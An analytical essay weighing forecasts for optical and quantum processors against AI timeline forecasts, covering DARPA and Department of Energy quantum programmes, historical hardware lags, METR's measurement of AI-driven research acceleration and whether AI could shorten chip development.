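DARPA listed 15 active companies in October 2026. If their chances of success are equal and independent, each needs a chance of only about 4.5 percent for the odds of at least one success to pass 50 percent. If only the six companies in Stage C are counted, each needs about 11 percent. DARPA can therefore expect a success without having much confidence in any particular company.

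The calculation is too optimistic because the companies share some obstacles. All of them need error correction to keep working at a scale nobody has tried, and customers with problems valuable enough to cover the cost. If there are too few such problems, all the companies will fail together.

### The Department of Energy's roadmap

The US Department of Energy published a more cautious timeline in October 2024. A committee of experts expected the first small error-corrected quantum computers between 2029 and 2034. It expected large ones with transformative scientific uses between 2034 and 2044, and very large fault-tolerant machines after that. The committee stressed that the exact timing was uncertain.

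The committee's timeline is not a fully independent check on the companies, because six of the 19 people named on the committee worked for firms that develop quantum computers, including Google, IBM, IonQ and Microsoft. The committee also noted that its timeline roughly matched the roadmaps of leading companies.

Less than two years later, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026) described a competition to demonstrate fault-tolerant machines in 2028, with logical qubits "numbering in the low hundreds". That is a year before the committee expected even small error-corrected computers.

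The Department of Energy's target for fault-tolerant quantum computing is a goal rather than a forecast, and most of the money behind it is conditional. The Vanguard USA's *DOE names 8 problems to judge fault-tolerant quantum systems* reports that the department plans to spend up to $215 million but has only $2.5 million from the 2026 budget. The largest prize pool is $100 million for machines with at least 100 logical qubits, and there are further pools of $50 million each for reaching 150 and 200. The department pays these prizes only for working machines, so a company gains little by entering with an unrealistic date.

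The department has also listed eight areas it would count as scientifically relevant. They include chemical reactions, quantum materials and nuclear physics, but not training neural networks. Entrants must compare their results with the best ordinary methods.

### A survey of experts

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body, regularly asks quantum specialists how soon a quantum computer could break 2048-bit RSA encryption within a day. In its 2024 survey, 32 experts put the chance of this within ten years at 19 to 34 percent on average. Respondents choose from bands of probability, so the two figures are the averages calculated from the bottom and top of the chosen bands.

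The survey result is consistent with DARPA's estimate of more than 50 percent by 2033. Breaking RSA in a day is harder than solving a few valuable chemistry problems, and the survey came before Gidney's 2025 design sharply cut the number of qubits needed. Unlike the IEEE Spectrum panel, the experts surveyed mostly work on quantum computing. They know its problems well, but they probably entered the field believing those problems could be solved.

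### Who gains from early and late dates

In January 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told financial analysts that 15 years would be early for "very useful" quantum computers and 30 would be late. He thought many people would believe an estimate of 20 years, which would mean about 2045. The next day, IonQ's shares fell by almost 40 percent.

Huang soon softened his view. In March he invited quantum executives to an Nvidia conference to explain why he had been wrong, and in June he said in Paris that quantum computing was reaching an inflection point and could help with some interesting problems in the coming years. This doesn't necessarily contradict his original estimate of 20 years, because a machine can help with some interesting problems long before it is very useful. That estimate was also only slightly later than the Department of Energy's range for large error-corrected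 computers.

Nvidia has reasons to favour either early or late dates. Late dates reassure its customers and shareholders, because it sells the GPUs that a new kind of computer might replace. But early dates also help Nvidia, because it sells hardware and software for running quantum computers alongside GPUs, and in 2025 it invested in Quantinuum and PsiQuantum.

Start-ups have an incentive to promise early dates because they need money years before they have a useful product, and few investors will fund a machine due in 2045. DARPA's rules add to that incentive, since a company that expects to succeed in 2036 does not fit a programme with a 2033 target. Therefore, the many roadmaps that now end in 2029 or 2030 provide less independent support for those dates than their number suggests.

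A company's spending is a better sign than its roadmap that it believes its predicted date. IBM plans to invest more than $10 billion in quantum computing over five years (IBM, 2026). But a company can believe its date and still be wrong, as IBM was when it spent heavily on Josephson computers.

Deadlines for changing encryption are also sometimes mistaken for forecasts. The US military wants quantum-resistant encryption on its most important systems by 2030. An enemy can copy encrypted data today and decode it years later, so switching early makes sense even if a quantum computer that can break current encryption is unlikely by then.

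When a company promises a specific device within about two years, it usually delivers something close to it. Q.ANT's plan to sell its next systems in the second half of 2027 is one such promise. A company's date for useful work is better treated as the earliest plausible one, with a delay of several years more likely than not. This suggests roughly even odds that a quantum computer worth more than it costs will exist by the mid-2030s, a little later than DARPA expects. That estimate is a judgement, and it would change quickly if one of the Stage C machines passed its tests.

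## What the lags imply for AI timelines

Even odds of a useful quantum computer by the mid-2030s would be quick for new computing hardware. It would still be late by the standards of some AI forecasts, which expect machines to take over AI research itself in 2027. The argument that optical and quantum processors will come too late to affect near-term AI has four premises:

1. A new substrate takes a decade or more to go from laboratory demonstration to volume production.
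2. Optical and quantum processors still have much of that time ahead of them.
3. The AI in question will arrive sooner.
4. Nothing, including AI itself, will shorten the wait by much.

If all four claims are true, near-term AI will run on silicon. The historical cases mostly support the claim that new substrates take a decade or more to reach the market, at least when they need a new manufacturing process. The changes that took three to five years all used existing production lines.

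The same lags would delay AI only if it couldn't become good or cheap enough on silicon. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued in detail that it couldn't, and their forecast is a good test of whether AI needs new hardware.

### How much of the lag remains

The six silicon technologies took 12 to 40 years to go from first prototype to high-volume manufacture, with a median of 24.5 years. The table applies those lags to three possible starting dates.

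| Starting event | Year | After 12 years | After 24.5 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodman's optical multiplier | 1978 | 1990 | 2002–03 | 2018 |
| Optical matrix multiplication on a silicon chip | 2017 | 2029 | 2041–42 | 2057 |
| An early two-qubit gate with trapped ions | 1995 | 2007 | 2019–20 | 2035 |

Optical processors have already taken eight years longer to reach the market than the slowest silicon technology, if we count from Goodman's 1978 machine. Part of that delay, as with hafnium, came from a lack of buyers, because few customers needed enormous numbers of matrix multiplications before neural networks became popular in the 2010s. The delay could also mean that optical processors have a lasting problem. The 2017 chip is a better starting point for most companies, because it is much closer to what they now want to sell than Goodman's row of lamps, mask and lenses.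 Lumai's open-space design has more in common with Goodman's machine.

For optical processors, nine years have passed since 2017. All six earlier technologies took longer than that to reach the market, so all six remain useful comparisons. Their median lag would put optical processors on the market in about 2042. For quantum computers, 31 years have passed since 1995. Only the two slowest silicon technologies took longer than that, and their lags would put quantum computers on the market in 2029 or 2035. Those dates happen to match many company roadmaps, but two cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

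Estimates for optical chips are earlier when the lag is measured from a late prototype. The silicon technologies took 4 to 18 years to go from that stage to volume production, with a median of 12.5. If the processors that Lightmatter and Lightelligence described in 2025 count as late prototypes, the same lags would put volume production between 2029 and 2043, with a median around 2037.

Counted from either starting point, two of the six lags end by 2035. If optical processors have a 50 percent chance of ever reaching volume production, their chance of reaching it by 2035 is 0.5 × 2/6, or about 17 percent. The assumed 50 percent is higher than the 5 to 20 percent for replacing silicon in general-purpose computing because an optical processor only has to take over one task. Q.ANT's plan to sell its next systems in late 2027 is a reason for a somewhat higher estimate, though a first commercial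 system can come years before volume production.

Even after a new processor reaches volume production, it could take years more to supply much of the world's AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders roughly estimate that an order of a thousand GPUs takes weeks to months to fill. An order of a hundred thousand takes months to years, because Nvidia has to get more capacity from TSMC, and an order of ten million takes three to five years, because TSMC has to build new factories. A company that had just begun volume production of a new processor would face these delays too, and would have less influence with its suppliers than Nvidia does.

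### AI forecasts made in 2026

The AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, has published some of the shortest AI timelines. One of its milestones is the *automated coder*, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

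*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives a simple way to estimate when an automated coder will arrive. It assumes that if AI speeds up programming by a factor of *u*, then *u* − 1, the speed that AI adds, doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median guesses were that *u* was 2 at the time, that *u* − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a *u* of 20. For *u* − 1 to grow from 1 to 19 would take about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the date would be November 2027. The doubling time comes partly from surveys in which Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up, and people may overestimate how much a tool helps them.

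The group shortened its forecasts sharply in November, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that studies AI capabilities and risks, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

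In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4 percent. All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the best human researchers and no AI. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

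These forecasts depend heavily on one uncertain measurement. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Lifland and colleagues published their update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

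Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked a panel when AI would outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical job. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) in 2047. The survey ran in April and May, before METR's report.

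The last column of the table shows how many of the six silicon lags would have ended by each date if they had started in 2017, the year of the optical chip.

| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Lags ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 0 of 6 |
| Halstead, August | Automated coder, 80 percent likely by this date | January 2035 | 1 of 6 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than nearly all professionals | 2047 | 4 of 6 |
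| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050 | 4 of 6 |

So the argument that new hardware will come too late works well for someone who expects very capable AI in 2027, but not for someone who expects it around 2050. By then, optical processors will have had more than 30 years to reach the market since the 2017 chip. If they are still not in volume production, the likely reason is that they weren't good enough, rather than a lack of time.

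Even if AI reached a milestone in 2027, a cheaper processor that arrived in 2032 could still affect how many AI systems people run and at what cost.

### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their 2023 forecast for an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking foundation. The contest was about whether AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less would exist by 2043. Sanders had studied possible successors to the transistor for his doctorate and worked at OpenAI. He and Allyn-Feuer multiplied the chances of ten necessary steps and got a probability of 0.4 percent, while the contest's judges put it at roughly 10 to 45 percent.

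They considered one step the least likely, with a chance of only 16 percent. At this step, the computing needed to do a person's work has to cost less than $25 an hour. They got to 16 percent as follows:

1. Earlier estimates of the brain's computing power started at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or one operation each time a signal crosses one of its 10¹⁵ synapses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied this by about 1,000, because one study had needed around 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate a single real one. They multiplied again by about 100, because a neuron keeps computing even when it doesn't fire. With some allowance for uncertainty, this gave 10²⁰ to 10²¹.
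2. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and might cost $2.50 an hour at scale. Matching a brain would therefore cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.
3. The $25 also has to pay for training and, for many jobs, a robot body. The cost therefore has to fall by about five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold.
4. They expected a 10- to 100-fold improvement in hardware over about 15 years, with small chances of more or less.
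5. AI might need more or less computing than a brain. They divided the possibilities into ten ranges, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to 100,000 brains or more, and gave each a 10 percent chance.

The table combines the last two steps. Each contribution is 10 percent of the chance that hardware improves enough.

| Operations a second that AI needs | Improvement needed | Chance of at least that improvement | Contribution |
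|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ or less | 10 times | 98% | 9.8% |
| About 10¹⁷ | 100 times | 48% | 4.8% |
| About 10¹⁸ | 1,000 times | 8% | 0.8% |
| About 10¹⁹ | 10,000 times | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10²⁰ or more | More than they thought plausible | about 0% | about 0% |

The contributions add up to 15.6 percent, which they rounded to 16.

They were even less hopeful about energy. Running 10²¹ operations a second would take about a million H100s, and the electricity alone would cost around $100,000 an hour. Physics also limits how far transistors can improve. At room temperature, cutting the current through an ordinary transistor tenfold requires changing the gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts. A transistor therefore needs a minimum voltage to switch off properly, and the energy it uses depends on that voltage. Sanders's favourite alternative, the tunnel transistor, can avoid this limit, but they noted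 that researchers were aiming for a twofold improvement, not a 10,000-fold one.

A completely different substrate could in principle avoid these limits. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave less than a 1 percent chance that one would be in use at global scale by 2043, and 0.3 percent when they multiplied the probabilities of the separate steps. They called the lack of investment the clearest sign that no candidate was close. By April 2023, shares in the quantum companies D-Wave and Rigetti had each fallen 95 percent since the companies went public. The evidence from investment is now much weaker, since IBM alone plans to spend more than $10 billion on quantum computing and Lightmatter has raised $400 million in a single round. This funding doesn't guarantee a working device, but it makes it more likely that someone will find out whether one is possible.

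### Does AI need new hardware?

The forecast makes two separate claims. The history of computing supports the first, that new substrates are slow to arrive and usually fail. The second is that AI needs roughly as much computing as the forecast estimates a brain uses. A reader can accept the 0.3 percent estimate for a new substrate and still reject the 16 percent estimate for cheap AI.

New substrates matter very little to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast. Suppose a new substrate was certain to make computing 10,000 times cheaper. AI would then be affordable in the first four rows of the table, which raises the probability of that step from 16 percent to 40 percent. With the other nine steps unchanged, the overall forecast rises from 0.4 percent to 1 percent. They were more than 99 percent sure that if AI reached human cost by 2043, the main reason would be that it needed far less computing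 than a brain.

Current AI systems suggest that AI needs far less computation than a brain for many kinds of work. Suppose a language model uses 500 billion weights for each *token* (a word or part of a word) and writes 100 tokens a second. Each weight takes about two operations, so the model does about 10¹⁴ operations a second. That is a millionth of the lower estimate for a brain and well within the first row of the table, where the chance of affordable AI is 98 percent.

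Models that run on silicon already do part of the work of AI researchers. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees using the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive, on average, as they would be without AI. This figure probably greatly overstates the gain in research speed, since METR found that the company's overall progress had only about doubled. Human researchers remain in control of the work. But even a much smaller gain would show that AI can do valuable research with far less computing than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought a brain uses.

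None of this refutes the 2043 forecast, which covered nearly all valuable work, including physical work, and explicitly excluded AI that was cheap but uneven. 2043 is also still 16 years away. An AI that works for hours on a hard problem, or runs as many copies at once, needs far more computing than the single stream in the example. But the forecasts for 2027 are about research, which needs no robot body and for which companies already pay far more than $25 an hour, so the required fall of five orders of magnitude doesn't apply to them.

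Costs have also fallen faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected. They projected that hardware price-performance would keep improving by 27 percent a year, a 38-fold gain over 15 years. Epoch AI's newer rate of 49 percent would give a nearly 400-fold gain, though it is based on only three years of data. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, the price would fall by five orders of magnitude in five to seven years. Passing a benchmark is easier than doing a job, so the cost of useful work may fall more slowly.

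The slow arrival of new computing hardware therefore delays AI only if silicon isn't good enough, and for research and programming, evidence increasingly suggests that it is. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Computing still matters, because the company's training runs kept growing.

A new substrate could still speed AI up without being necessary. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers also need chips to test their ideas. If AI gives them more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips for experiments. Allowing for this cuts the share of the acceleration due to AI to less than half. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

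*L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is the computing available for experiments. Doubling *C* alone makes progress 37 percent faster. A processor that provided ten times as much computing for the same money would make it 2.8 times faster, provided it could run the experiments and the company could buy enough of them. That would be a large effect, though silicon companies can also provide more computing by selling more chips.

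### Whether AI could shorten the lag

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the Oxford research institute Forethought, describes three ways AI could speed up its own development. AI could improve the software used to build AI, improve the design of chips and the processes for making them, and help produce more chips, for example by building factories. Forethought expects AI to automate the software work first and chip production last. Software improvements also have the shortest delay, the time needed to train new models, and improvements in chip production have the longest, the time needed to build new factories.

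An optical processor that an existing foundry can make mostly needs better chip technology. Hardware that uses an unfamiliar material or process also needs a new factory, so it would benefit fully from AI only once AI had sped up production too.

The total time depends mainly on the steps that speed up least. If step *i* normally takes *t*ᵢ years and AI makes it *s*ᵢ times faster, the whole project takes

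*T* = Σᵢ *t*ᵢ/*s*ᵢ

In this invented example, a new substrate would normally take 12 years.

| Step | Normal time (years) | Speed-up | Time with AI (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 6 | 10 times | 0.6 |
| Process development | 3 | 3 times | 1.0 |
| Building the factory | 3 | 1.2 times | 2.5 |
| Total | 12 | 2.9 times | 4.1 |

Making the research 100 times faster instead of 10 would save only about another six months. The factory would still take 2.5 years even if everything else were instant.

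AI would speed up the development of optical processors by less than the 2.9 times in the table, because their developers have already done much of the research. If three years of process development and three years of factory building remain, AI would cut the six years to 3.5, a speed-up of 1.7 times. If the developers could use an existing foundry line instead of building a factory, only the process development would remain, and AI would cut it from three years to one. The speed-up would be largest for a device that exists only as an idea, but such a device also has the most work left.

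Process development is hard to speed up because it depends on physical trials. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that making a chip takes months and that engineers learn much of what they need by experiment. If each trial batch takes three months and a team needs 12 in a row, the trials take three years. AI could reduce the number of batches to four by analysing each one better and choosing better trials, which would give the threefold speed-up in the table. But each batch would still take three months, and the finished chips would still have to pass months of reliability tests.

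The chip shortage that began in 2020 is good evidence that chip production is hard to expand quickly, even when customers are desperate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that carmakers lost an estimated $210 billion of revenue in 2021 because they couldn't get chips, most of them fairly simple ones. The industry still took about three years to meet this demand, although companies had plenty of money and skilled staff and the technology already existed. In late 2022, some of the machines needed to expand production had lead times of 24 to 30 months. AI could perhaps improve the planning, but it could not deliver cleanrooms and machines much sooner until it could also speed up construction and machine-building.

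The case that AI will shorten hardware lags therefore rests mostly on what it has done for software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* cites a 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought that automating AI research would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one, and possibly ten years into one. That estimate depends on how much progress algorithmic research has produced in the past, and research on chip processes may produce quite different gains. METR's study covers AI research, and nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement for chip development. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that early human-level AI would face "the same exact difficulties as us humans" in replacing the transistor.

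The main model in the AI Futures Project's August update leaves out the automation of hardware research, so two of its three forecasters guessed at the size of the effect and adjusted for it by hand. Lifland shortened the expected time from the automated coder to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. Halstead capped that time at two years, five years, ten years or not at all, giving each option equal probability. Halstead thought that including automated hardware research would make a wait of more than five years quite unlikely.

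The order of events also limits how much AI-designed hardware can affect the arrival of AI. Suppose AI became able to do most chip engineering in 2028, and a company then started the 12-year project in the table. It would finish in about 2032. The new substrate couldn't have helped create the AI that developed it, though it could make later systems cheaper or more capable. Even a large speed-up in hardware development would come too late to affect a forecast of capable AI in 2027. If the forecast is for the 2040s, the speed-up could bring a new substrate into use years before capable AI arrives, particularly if AI became good at chip engineering well before it could do everything else.

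### Shortages of chips and power

Shortages could also speed the adoption of new hardware, because a buyer who can't get enough GPUs may accept an unfamiliar processor. A shortage of electricity could have an even stronger effect. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that electricity made up only about 10 percent of the total cost of an A100. Halving its energy use would have saved about 5 percent, too little to persuade buyers to rewrite their software. But if a data centre already uses all the power it can get, a chip that does twice as many operations per watt doubles the output of the whole site.

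Today's commercial optical designs would make a power shortage worse, because they do fewer operations per watt than a GPU of similar precision. To ease one, they would need something like the four- to fivefold saving that Q.ANT has so far only simulated. Shortages can also hurt newcomers, who need packaging, lasers and engineers that larger companies have already reserved. Q.ANT's 90 nm process might be an advantage, because it doesn't compete with GPUs for the most advanced production lines.

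The pressure to develop new hardware would grow if AI began to do a large share of the world's work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that using AI to do 10 percent of human labour, on hardware 100 times as efficient as the H100, would take between 300,000 and 30 million wafers of chips and between 30 and 3,000 one-gigawatt power stations. Silicon could probably manage the lower end of that range. At the upper end, a substrate that used a tenth of the energy would save the output of 2,700 power stations. Companies would then have a very strong reason to pay for its development, even if it arrived years after the AI it was meant to run.
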